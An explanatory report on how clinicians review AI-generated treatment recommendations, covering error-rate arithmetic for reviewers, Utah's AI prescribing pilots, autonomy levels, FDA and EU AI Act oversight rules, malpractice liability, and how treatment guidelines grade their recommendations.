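# Human Review of AI Treatment Recommendations Against Clinical Guidelines

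## What human review of an AI recommendation involves

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information, warnings or recommendations about a particular patient. Much of what it delivers comes from treatment guidelines, which are published recommendations, based on evidence and expert judgement, for treating a condition. A guideline for high blood pressure might specify which drug to try first and when to switch to another. The eCQI Resource Center's *Clinical decision support (CDS)*, an entry in a US government glossary, gives alerts, reminders and guidelines as examples of what the software provides to care teams.

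AI systems now produce some treatment recommendations, and some of these are wrong. A common safeguard is a reviewer, a qualified person who accepts, changes or rejects the AI's output before it takes effect. A reviewer's decision not to follow the recommendation is called an override. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that the European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to reverse, override or disregard its output.

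### Approving each case, or watching over many

Some AI systems only advise, and the clinician still makes the decision and writes the order. Others issue a preliminary decision, which takes effect only once a person approves it. The company Nolla Health began a pilot of this second kind in Utah in September 2026. Adults with non-severe acne use an app, the AI selects a topical treatment from a preapproved list of pathways, and a licensed physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

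This is case-by-case review, often called "human in the loop". If the reviewer is absent, the patient gets no prescription. In supervisory review, or "human on the loop", the system acts while people watch, sample and intervene, so the prescription goes through even if the reviewer is absent. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines supervisory review in causal terms: the process produces a decision without human action, but a person can prevent, modify or override it.

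The same software can move from one kind of review to the other. In Nolla's second stage, with 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions on its own and a physician reviews them daily; in the third, physicians review a weekly sample. Utah planned a similar sequence for Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) lays out three phases: first a physician approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, then clinicians review renewals soon after the AI issues them, and finally they check a random sample. The department wrote that letter in April 2026 because 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board had asked it to suspend the pilot. It declined, arguing that a physician was reviewing every refill decision and the pilot was therefore "already operating safely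 at the standard of care", an argument that depends on the quality of the physician's review.

People use "human in the loop" to mean much more than reviewing single recommendations. The American Medical Informatics Association's *Proposed Policy Positions* calls the concept "widely endorsed but poorly defined" and splits it into four loops, covering how people design a tool, use it with patients, approve it for deployment and monitor it afterwards. Only the "clinical loop", where a clinician accepts, modifies or overrides an output, involves reviewing single recommendations. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one patient's AI-written report, from systemic oversight, such as a designer watching many cases for signs that the model's performance has drifted. They would judge either kind by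 whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and they warn that overseers can miss errors and introduce new ones. A separate, earlier decision sets how much an AI may do before a person steps in and who is responsible for the result.

### From rules to language models

Computer advice on treatment began as academic research in the 1970s. *CLIN-LLM* names MYCIN, a program by Edward Shortliffe and colleagues that reasoned about infectious diseases from rules, as an early example. Such programs handled free text poorly and were hard to extend to other fields of medicine. Developers later built decision support into electronic health records and drug-ordering software. *The Infectious Diseases Orchestrator* describes how if-then rules in these systems flag drug interactions and trigger allergy checks, and how machine-learning models were later added to predict conditions such as sepsis.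 Most systems still run on rules written by experts, according to *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing*. *Generative artificial intelligence in graduate medical education* contrasts their often unspecific or badly timed alerts with the promise of large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that produce text, such as a treatment plan, in reply to a prompt. An LLM can read a doctor's free-text notes and answer follow-up questions. LLMs also change the reviewer's job, because a clinician who doubts an alert can look up the rule behind it but may find no such rule behind an LLM's fluent answer. *A roadmap for medical large language models* cautions that merely plausible suggestions can sway clinical judgement.

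### Four outcomes

A recommendation is right or wrong, and the reviewer accepts or overrides it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | The patient gets sound treatment | False override: something worse replaces sound treatment |
| **AI is wrong** | Missed error: the patient gets the wrong treatment | Caught error: the right treatment replaces the wrong one |

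The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects. The false override rate is the share of sound recommendations that the reviewer replaces with something worse. Psychologists who study machine advice call accepting incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance (*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 2026).

Some experiments count over-reliance differently. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) has participants give their own answer, see the AI's, and then decide whether to switch. It defines over-reliance as abandoning a right answer for the AI's wrong one. None of its four categories covers someone who starts with a wrong answer that the AI then confirms, even though a physician who did this would still have missed an error in the patient's treatment. The scheme can also be hard to apply outside an experiment, because a physician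 approving a drafted prescription may not record an answer before seeing the AI's.

Published results from deployments tend to give how often physicians agreed with the AI, rather than either of these rates. In five months of data from the Doctronic pilot, reported in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the remaining 28% to a physician. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals; in the other 9% they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The 91% is the total of the table's left-hand column, which includes both sound renewals and missed errors. It could come from an AI that was always right and physicians who were sometimes too cautious, or equally from an AI that was wrong in 15% of these renewals and physicians who noticed 9 of every 15 errors.

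According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, Doctronic analysed cases in which its system and the supervising clinicians disagreed, and none of those reported in the early months was rated above "minor-to-moderate risk". The office had also received no reports of serious safety incidents. This analysis is useful, but it cannot find missed errors, because in those cases the physician agreed with the AI. Filling in all four cells requires an independent judgement of the right treatment, including in cases where the physician and the AI agreed.

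### When review reduces errors

Suppose such a judgement exists. Write *e* for the AI's error rate, *c* for the reviewer's catch rate and *f* for the false override rate. Without review, the share of patients who get a wrong recommendation is *e*. With review it has two parts: the errors the reviewer misses, *e* × (1 − *c*), and the errors the reviewer creates, (1 − *e*) × *f*. Review lowers the total only if

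*e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *f* < *e*

which simplifies to

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

On the left are the errors the reviewer removes and on the right the errors the reviewer adds. Collecting the terms in *e* gives the break-even point, the AI error rate at which the two cancel:

*e* = *f* / (*c* + *f*).

Take a reviewer who catches 60% of wrong recommendations and spoils 4% of sound ones, and give that reviewer 1,000 recommendations. (The two rates are illustrative; measured ones come later.)

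| AI error rate | Errors before review | Caught | Missed | Added by false overrides | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 120 | 80 | 32 | 112 |
| 6.25% (break-even) | 62.5 | 37.5 | 25 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 20 | 38 | 58 |

Review removes almost half of the weaker AI's errors but adds eight errors to the stronger AI's total. The reviewer is equally skilled in both rows, but the stronger AI leaves fewer errors to catch and more sound recommendations that the reviewer could wrongly override. Even a small false override rate therefore does a lot of damage. At an error rate of 5%, it applies to 950 of every 1,000 recommendations, while the catch rate applies to only 50.

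A hospital with an accurate AI may gain more from reducing false overrides than from helping reviewers catch more of the AI's errors. Halving the false override rate *f* from 4% to 2% lowers the break-even point from 6.25% to about 3.2%, while raising the catch rate *c* from 60% to 90% lowers it only to about 4.3%.

The comparison throughout is between AI with review and the same AI without it. The formula does not measure whether either is better than a clinician working alone.

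### What the formula assumes

The arithmetic assumes that the reviewer replaces a caught error with the right action and that a false override replaces a right action with a wrong one. But a physician may see that a dose is too high and choose one that is too low. This override is not a catch, because the patient still gets a wrong dose. A physician may also replace the recommended drug with another that the guideline ranks equally, which does not harm the patient and should not count toward *f*. Anyone estimating the two rates from hospital records therefore needs to know what the reviewer ordered instead.

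The table also counts every error equally, although medical errors vary greatly in seriousness. In the 5% row, review removes 30 errors and adds 38. Review would still do more good than harm if the errors it removed were, on average, about 1.3 times as serious as those it added. That is plausible where reviewers notice dangerous mistakes more readily than trivial ones, but the added errors could just as easily be the more serious ones.

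Review also takes the reviewer's time, which has a cost. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for software that reads entries from financial documents, and the same rule applies to treatment recommendations. Review is worth its cost only if the AI's chance of error exceeds the chance of error that remains after review, plus the cost of one review divided by the loss from one error. In the 20% row, the remaining chance of error is 11.2%, so a review is worthwhile if it costs less than 8.8% of the loss from an error. In the 5% row, the remaining chance is 5.8%, which is higher than without review, so review would not be worthwhile even if it were free.

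Checking can take more time than it saves, even if the reviewer never makes a correct draft worse. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker searching an AI's draft for a mistake. In its example, a mistake takes an average of five minutes to find and ten to repair, while a missed one takes up ten hours later. Checking then wastes time overall if fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are defective. This threshold is far below 6.25% because Lijo assumes that repaired drafts are sound and leaves out false overrides, so needless checking wastes minutes but does no other harm. Lijo calculates that it takes 352 audited drafts without a single failure to establish with 95% confidence that an AI's defect rate is below the threshold.

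The weakest assumption may be that *c* stays constant while *e* changes. In Lijo's model the worker decides how long to look, and looks for less time when mistakes are rarer. On the same figures, a worker who knows the true error rate would spend about 16 minutes on a draft and catch 96% of errors when 20% of drafts are defective. At 5% the worker would spend about 9 minutes and catch 83%, and at 1% less than a minute, catching 15%. Given those costs, spending less time is a sensible choice rather than carelessness. People also get worse at the task without choosing to. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, so the errors an improved AI still makes are harder to find. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, could lower the catch rate further.

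The break-even point rises when the reviewer catches a smaller share of errors. If the reviewer in the table caught only 40% of errors once the AI had improved to a 5% error rate, review would increase the number of errors from 50 to 68, and the break-even point would be about 9%.

*Humanwashing* (2026) reports a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred peer-reviewed studies of decision systems, in which people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance where the AI outperformed the people and improved it where the AI did not. This is consistent with the break-even arithmetic, though the studies covered many kinds of decision besides treatment. *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Olawade, Plabon and colleagues, 2026) concludes that clinicians working with AI get better results than either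 clinicians or AI alone. However, it is a narrative review with no pooled estimates or standardised data extraction, so it does not show how often the combination did worse or how good the AI was in those cases.

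## Deciding what the AI may do and who answers for it

Before anyone reviews an AI's recommendations, the organisation using it has to decide whether the AI may only advise or may also act. A hospital could let the same software display a guideline, recommend a drug, fill in the prescription, or send it to the pharmacy. Each arrangement gives the physician a different job and a different share of the responsibility if the patient is harmed.

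### Five levels of autonomy

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose a scale from A0 to A4 for describing this choice. The table applies it to a patient with high blood pressure. (The levels are Liu and Liu's; the examples are illustrative.)

| Level | Name | Treatment example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The software displays the patient's recent readings beside the relevant page of the guideline |
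| A1 | Advisory decision support | It recommends adding a second drug, and the physician decides and writes the order |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | It fills in the prescription, which goes to the pharmacy only once the physician approves it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | It raises the dose by itself, within limits that physicians set in advance |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | It manages the patient's blood pressure for months, changing drugs, doses and test dates as readings come in |

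The level depends on whether the software has authority to carry out the action and whether a person authorises that action in the particular case. Liu and Liu also record how strongly the output influences the decision, how far ahead the system acts and whether its scope can change, but only to describe the system further. The scale therefore measures formal authority, so a system is still A1 even if a physician copies out its every recommendation without thinking and the software is in effect choosing the treatment.

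A level applies to one task and one action in one workflow, so a single product can have several levels. The blood-pressure software might order routine potassium tests by itself (A3) but only advise on drugs (A1).

Liu and Liu draw an "action-enablement boundary" between A1 and A2, where the software starts preparing ready-to-execute orders. At A1 the physician must choose and enter the drug and dose, and may notice a mistake while doing so. At A2 the order already exists, and accepting it takes less effort than changing it. Liu and Liu would therefore require explicit, informed authorisation of each case before the system releases the order. A preliminary decision, such as a Nolla acne prescription awaiting a physician's approval, is at A2.

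The "delegation boundary" lies between A2 and A3. Beyond it, review becomes supervisory rather than case by case, and the software acts without anyone approving the particular case, although people may have approved that kind of action in advance. Nolla's plan crosses this boundary after the first 100 patients, even if the software stays the same. The Doctronic renewal pilot had not crossed it by early November 2026, when a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request, according to Tanner (2026) in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that Utah approved three more pilots in October that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* presents a similar scale and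 also places the critical transition where advice gives way to delegated execution.

A physician's signature does not always show which side of the delegation boundary a system is on. In November 2026 Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published draft legislation that defines "meaningful review". A licensed provider must evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient, and must have the authority to change or reject it. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a newsletter article, lists five arrangements that would not count:

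- spot checks on some of the outputs
- review that comes too late, once the patient has already received the output
- verifying that the software ran, or that someone filled in a form, without judging the advice itself
- a default under which the output takes effect unless a clinician blocks it
- review by a clinician whose workload, time or information does not allow a proper judgement of each output.

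The last exclusion could matter most in practice. The draft classes a system that diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review as "integrated autonomous", and would permit such systems only under a temporary agreement with the state. A clinic's A2 system might therefore legally count as autonomous if one physician approved hundreds of its prescriptions an hour. The draft has no bill number yet, and the office describes it as "not set in stone".

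### Choosing a level

How much authority to give an AI depends partly on how easily someone could detect and undo its mistakes. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* offers a procedure for deciding this. A hospital divides its workflow into small tasks, such as summarising a record or reviewing medication, and rates each by clinical risk, urgency, how easily a person can verify the output and how much the task depends on a physician's judgement of context. It then looks for reasons to require more review, such as the potential for severe or irreversible harm, and decides who may act on the output and who must supervise. The procedure rules out delegating some tasks at all, including high-stakes treatment decisions whose outputs are hard to verify.

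On these criteria, raising the dose of a blood-pressure drug by one step is a better candidate for A3 than starting chemotherapy. The patient's next readings will show whether the change worked, and the physician can usually reverse it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* likewise recommends placing human oversight before actions that are irreversible or have serious consequences, instead of adding a nominal check at the end.

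In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) propose letting the AI act alone on a defined subset of cases and support clinicians on the rest. This could save a great deal of time if many cases are easy and the system can recognise them. If it wrongly places a patient in the easy group, no clinician reviews the AI's decision, so the hospital would need to test the sorting as carefully as the treatment advice.

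Liu and Liu propose that the organisation record its choice in two documents. An "automation scope of practice" states what the system may do and under what conditions, much as a hospital records which procedures a nurse or surgeon may perform. An "autonomy safety case" links that authority to evidence from the particular deployment and states the remaining risks. If the supporting conditions do not hold, the hospital withholds, reduces or suspends the authority. According to Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, the American Medical Association similarly holds that evidence must justify any clinical authority given to AI agents.

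Utah's draft would require hospitals to keep some of this record. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, a hospital would have to state in writing each AI tool's version, its legal class and the patients it is used for. The hospital would also have to state who may act on the output, when a clinician must review or overrule it, whom the hospital tells when the tool fails, and who is legally answerable.

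Nobody yet knows whether two hospitals would give the same system the same level. Liu and Liu list this among the questions for independent evaluation. They hold that A1 or A2 may remain the right choice for a given task, and they do not treat a higher level as progress.

### When US law exempts decision support

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software. In December 2016 Congress excluded certain decision support from the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued in January, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. Software is exempt only if it meets all four criteria:

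1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from other measuring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives that professional recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
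4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

Small differences in the data can determine whether software counts as a medical device. The FDA counts a single laboratory glucose result as medical information, but it counts repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, so software that analyses those readings remains a device. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their caregivers is also a device, because the exemption covers only advice to healthcare professionals.

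The fourth criterion of the legal test concerns the reviewer. The FDA recommends that developers state who should use the software and for which patients, identify the data it needs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated it. It also recommends that the output give the physician relevant facts about the patient and identify any missing data.

Two of the agency's examples show how much detail it expects. Software that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease can qualify if, among other things, it identifies the guideline, explains how the patient matches the guideline's criteria and indicates whether any expected data are missing. Software that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies does not qualify if it does not provide the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient. In the second example, the physician knows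 what data went in and has time to think, but cannot check why one treatment ranks above another.

An LLM makes this kind of review harder because its explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. If it quotes the guideline passage and patient data that support its recommendation, the physician can at least check the recommendation against them. This may not satisfy the FDA, which also recommends that developers describe the software's general approach and validation results.

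The criterion concerns what the developer intends and provides, so a product can qualify even if the physicians who use it never open the explanation.

### Urgent decisions and single recommendations

The FDA says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the fourth criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice independently. It adds that automation bias increases in urgent situations, when the user cannot adequately consider other information. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, therefore remains a device, as does software that estimates patients' risk of poisoning by the heart drug digoxin and indicates an antidote for those at high risk.

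Hospitals can still use such software, but it stays under FDA oversight because the agency does not expect a rushed physician to be an adequate check. In its examples of exempt software, the FDA expects the user to have sufficient time. A hospital can take that time away by assigning too many cases, even when the patient's condition is not urgent. Utah's definition of meaningful review addresses workload directly.

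The FDA interprets the third criterion as covering information and options that a professional can weigh, so software that gives one specific treatment output or directive does not meet it. Many guidelines, however, recommend a single treatment for a particular kind of patient, and an accurate summary of them would contain only one option. Under its enforcement discretion policy, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The FDA could change this policy without a change in the law.

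One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotic use. If the same software also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, the agency would oversee it as a device. Another example is software that recommends a single pathway of care, such as referral to a spine surgeon, for a patient with chronic low back pain. The policy would not cover the same advice for acute back pain after an injury, where the patient may need immediate treatment.

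The developer will usually be the first to judge whether only one option is appropriate. If the developer is wrong, the physician sees one treatment and no sign that the guideline allows others.

The following examples from the guidance would all be A1 on Liu and Liu's scale, provided the physician makes the decision and writes the order.

| What the software gives the physician | FDA position | Reason |
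|---|---|---|
| Options for end-stage kidney disease, with the guideline and the patient's match to it | Exempt | Meets all four criteria |
| One antibiotic, chosen from symptoms and history | Enforcement discretion | Gives a single recommendation, where only one is appropriate |
| An antidote for patients at high risk of digoxin poisoning | Device | Gives a specific directive in an urgent decision |
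| A radiotherapy plan based on CT scans | Device | Analyses images and gives a specific directive |

A hospital therefore cannot infer either a product's autonomy or its regulatory status from the other. The FDA does not require developers to demonstrate that exempt software is accurate before selling it, so the hospital has to do more of the testing.

### What European law requires of overseers

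In the United States, software that gives treatment advice can be exempt from device regulation partly because physicians can check that advice. In the European Union, *Article 14* of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop or market high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use.

The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it safely. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

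Article 14 does not require a person to approve every treatment recommendation. Supervisory review could satisfy it for some systems, if the overseers can intervene effectively. It requires two people to verify a result only when the system is used for remote biometric identification.

A provider can design a stop button and write a warning about over-reliance, but the hospital decides how many cases each physician reviews. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. It also examines how hard the awareness requirement would be to enforce. A regulator can verify that a warning exists much more easily than that a physician was still aware of the danger after approving dozens of prescriptions.

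These requirements do not yet apply to medical software. The AI Act treats such software as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, this covers the vast majority of AI-enabled medical devices, including clinical decision support. Some low-risk devices that manufacturers certify themselves may not be covered. The requirements were due to apply to these products on 2 August 2027, but a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), confirms the new date. The delay was partly because the technical standards were not ready. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

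Article 14 may also apply in a reduced form. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Osborne Clarke, 2026) shows that the amended Act allows limits on specific requirements, including those on human oversight, where device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify those limits. In December 2025 it also proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent. A hospital buying software in late 2026 can use Article 14 as a checklist, but cannot assume that the product complies with it.

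### Who is liable when the advice is wrong

In an American malpractice case, the patient generally must show that the clinician's care fell below the standard of a reasonably competent clinician and that this caused an injury. Guidelines can serve as evidence of that standard. A physician who follows wrong advice from an AI may be liable, because the advice does not by itself show that the treatment was reasonable. A physician who rejects sound advice may also be liable if the treatment chosen instead was substandard and harmed the patient. Replacing the recommended drug with an equally good one should not create liability.

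Utah's draft would give clinicians some protection when they follow an AI. Using AI, or declining to use it, would not in itself breach the standard of care. A clinician who acted on a wrong output would be presumed to have met the standard if nothing the system showed could reasonably have revealed the error. The patient's lawyer could overturn the presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the error.

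Suppose an AI recommends a dose too high for a patient with poor kidney function. If the screen also showed the abnormal kidney test, the patient's lawyer could argue that the physician should have noticed. If the software omitted the test, the physician would have a better defence, though the lawyer could still argue that a reasonable physician would have opened the record.

Showing the basis of a recommendation, as the FDA recommends, makes errors easier to catch but also makes a missed error harder to excuse. A physician worried only about lawsuits might therefore prefer a less informative screen. The draft limits this problem by leaving hospitals and developers exposed to claims over how they selected, configured, deployed or monitored the system, so they could not safely hide information to protect their physicians.

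Liability would shift further for systems that act before a clinician reviews the output. According to Nonalgorithmic, anyone who controls such a system could be sued for malpractice as a health care provider, and a patient could recover full damages from any one of them. The developer would count as a controller, and a hospital that configures the system might too, since the definition includes anyone with the practical ability to configure or disable it. Crossing Liu and Liu's delegation boundary would, in effect, move much of the legal risk from the physician to the organisations that chose to cross it.

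Most evidence on how jurors treat a clinician who disagrees with an AI comes from radiology experiments. Nonalgorithmic describes a Brown University study in which 652 adults read a malpractice case about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed.

| What the mock jurors read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% |
| An AI had flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| An AI had flagged the bleed, and half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |

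The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but jurors judged the radiologist more harshly for disagreeing with an AI that was right. Telling jurors about the AI's false alarms removed this effect, but it may not have protected the radiologist any more than having no AI. If the researchers divided the participants evenly among these three versions, the gap between 56.3% and 48.8% could easily be due to chance, and smaller groups would make that gap even less certain.

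A second study found that about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after the AI flagged it. A clinician who forms a judgement before seeing the AI's answer may therefore be easier to defend, even if the final decision is the same.

The study used mock jurors, and the error was a missed diagnosis. Treatment cases could turn out differently, because a physician can often cite a guideline that permits more than one choice. Still, the results suggest that physicians have a legal reason to agree with an AI, and that hospitals could weaken that reason by measuring and disclosing how often the AI is wrong.

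### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the blame tends to fall on the nearest human, who had little control over the failure. Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, except that the human operator who takes the blame protects the technology and its makers.

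One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They made serious mistakes, but automation had also given pilots less practice at flying by hand, and it returned control to this crew when flying was unusually difficult. Elish argues that accounts of such accidents concentrate on the operator's errors and neglect the design that made those errors likely.

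A physician who approves an AI's prescriptions could be in a similar position. The developer chooses the model and the hospital sets the workload, but the physician signs the order. If the AI makes a rare mistake and the physician misses it in a one-minute review, the physician is an obvious person to blame because they signed.

The comparison fits better the less control the physician actually has. A physician with the full record, the guideline and 15 minutes to decide whether to add a blood-pressure drug has far more control than a pilot in a failing aircraft, so holding that physician responsible for missing a plain contraindication seems fair. The comparison fits better at A2 when the queue is long, and better still at A3 if the physician remains nominally responsible for actions that no one reviewed.

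Elish's argument also covers only some of the errors that remain after review. In the earlier example with a 5% error rate, the physician missed 20 of the AI's errors and created another 38 by overriding sound advice. The argument applies to the 20 missed errors, while the other 38 raise a different question, whether the physician had good reason to override. The mock-jury case is closer to this second group, because the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong. The results therefore do not show that people unfairly blame clinicians for an AI's own failures.

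A law like Utah's draft could prevent some of this misplaced blame. It would protect clinicians from liability for errors they could not reasonably detect, and would make those who control autonomous systems answer for the systems' errors. It would also bar hospitals from making the use of an AI tool a condition of employment, so a physician who distrusted a tool could refuse to use it. How well the law protected clinicians would depend largely on what juries considered reasonably detectable. An error can look obvious once jurors know the patient was harmed, and the physician may have to show how little time there was to catch it.

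### Why clinicians might have to own the decision

In a 2026 commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School argue from the patient's perspective that clinicians must remain accountable for treatment, however accurate AI becomes. They accept that AI can match or exceed physicians at some diagnostic tasks. UVA Research News summarises the commentary in *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026).

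Parsons and Rodman argue that a diagnosis may have a correct answer, but choosing a treatment also means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept. Guidelines rest on trials whose participants may differ from that patient in their other illnesses, circumstances or goals. They therefore think that departing from the technically correct answer is often good medicine, and that "someone must answer for that deviation". They add that a clinician who must answer for the result and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences.

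For an 85-year-old with an irregular heartbeat who falls often, a blood thinner would lower the risk of stroke and raise the risk of serious bleeding. An AI could estimate both risks more accurately than any physician, but that would not settle which one the patient would rather take. The argument that a clinician should own the decision is weaker when a dose exceeds a safe limit or the patient is allergic to the drug. Those recommendations are wrong, and the best checker is the person or system that catches the most errors without creating new ones. Treatment review includes both kinds of question, so the argument for a clinician owning the first kind does not show that a clinician should do all the checking.

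Routine renewals fall somewhere between the two. Tanner reports that Utah's medical licensing board argued that renewing a prescription requires clinical reassessment, a view close to Parsons and Rodman's. When a patient is stable and content with a drug, the remaining questions may be mostly factual, such as whether recent laboratory results are within safe limits, but the renewal is a new decision if the patient's health or wishes have changed.

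Parsons and Rodman's claim about incentives is also open to doubt. Accountability may make clinicians more careful, but it may also make them more defensive. If jurors are harsher on a physician who disagreed with an AI that proved right, a physician who expects to answer for the outcome has a reason to follow the AI even when the patient's circumstances favour something else. That would discourage the deviations that Parsons and Rodman want clinicians to take responsibility for. Their argument would be more convincing with evidence that accountable reviewers make better decisions, not just ones that are safer for themselves.

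They do come closer to Elish when they write that ownership is real "only when the clinician still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in the outcome. A physician who approves prescriptions too quickly to think about them has a stake but no real ownership. Elish could object that this is unfair to the physician, and Parsons and Rodman that no one is exercising judgement on the patient's behalf. A hospital that cites the physician's accountability as a safeguard would have to give the physician enough time and information to reason about the decision, or reduce the system's authority so that the physician decides first.

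Clinicians need not carry the responsibility alone. Although the AI bears no consequences for its errors, the company that sells it and the hospital that configures it can both be sued, which gives them a reason to reduce errors across all their patients. That incentive does not help them learn whether a particular patient, such as the 85-year-old, is more afraid of a stroke or a bleed.

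## Turning a treatment guideline into a standard for checking

A reviewer deciding whether an AI's treatment recommendation is right needs something to compare it with. Treatment guidelines are the obvious choice, but they are long documents written for clinicians and full of conditions and exceptions. Before a person or a computer can mark the AI's recommendation right or wrong, someone has to work out which patients each passage of the guideline covers, what it recommends and how strongly.

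### What a recommendation contains

*Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025) uses four parts (population, intervention, comparison and outcome) to frame the question a guideline panel has to answer. Suppose a guideline recommends that adults with mildly raised blood pressure and at least a 7.5% chance of heart disease or stroke within ten years start a drug and change their diet and exercise. The population is these adults, and the intervention is starting the drug. The panel also had to compare the drug with an alternative, such as lifestyle changes alone, on outcomes such as strokes prevented. A prescription for a good drug can still fail on population alone, for example if the patient's risk is only 3%.

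Many panels also grade their recommendations with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). They first rate the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, based on how confident they are that the estimated effect is close to the true one. Randomised trials start with a higher rating than observational studies. *Evidence-Based Clinical Recommendations on the Appropriateness of Prescriptions and Diagnostic Tests*, a guideline on food allergy in children, describes how the panel then adjusts the rating. The panel lowers it if the studies are biased, imprecise or inconsistent, if they address a somewhat different question, or if unfavourable results probably went unpublished. It can raise the rating of non-randomised studies if the effect is large, if it grows with the dose, or if the remaining biases would have hidden the effect instead of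 exaggerating it.

The panel then decides how strongly to recommend the action. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) states that a recommendation should be strong when the benefits clearly outweigh the harms and burdens, and conditional when the balance is less clear. Panels generally reserve strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty, but there are a few exceptions. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* gives the example of oseltamivir for avian influenza. The only evidence was indirect, from seasonal influenza, but the disease can kill and the drug's side effects are tolerable.

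The table compares strong and conditional recommendations. Its wording comes from several guidelines, including *Joint Clinical Practice Guideline on Benzodiazepine Tapering*, and the two middle rows follow *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline on prevention and treatment*. The last row is an inference from them.

| | Strong | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Typical wording | "We recommend", "clinicians should", "offer" | "We suggest", "clinicians can consider" |
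| Informed patients | All or almost all would choose it | Most would choose it, but a substantial number would not |
| Clinician's job | Give it to most patients | Help each patient choose according to their own values |
| What a reviewer should look for | The action, or a documented reason for leaving it out | The action, or a sign that the patient chose otherwise |

An AI that changes a guideline's "consider a second drug" to "start a second drug" names the right action but overstates how strongly the panel recommended it. The physician then reads an optional step as an instruction and has no reason to ask what the patient prefers.

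### One diagnosis, many branches

Guidelines often recommend different treatments for patients with the same diagnosis. In high blood pressure, for example, a very high reading with signs of organ damage needs emergency treatment. Kidney disease with protein in the urine is a reason to choose a type of drug called an ACE inhibitor, but pregnancy rules that drug out. A patient who developed a cough on an ACE inhibitor will usually switch to a related drug that rarely causes one.

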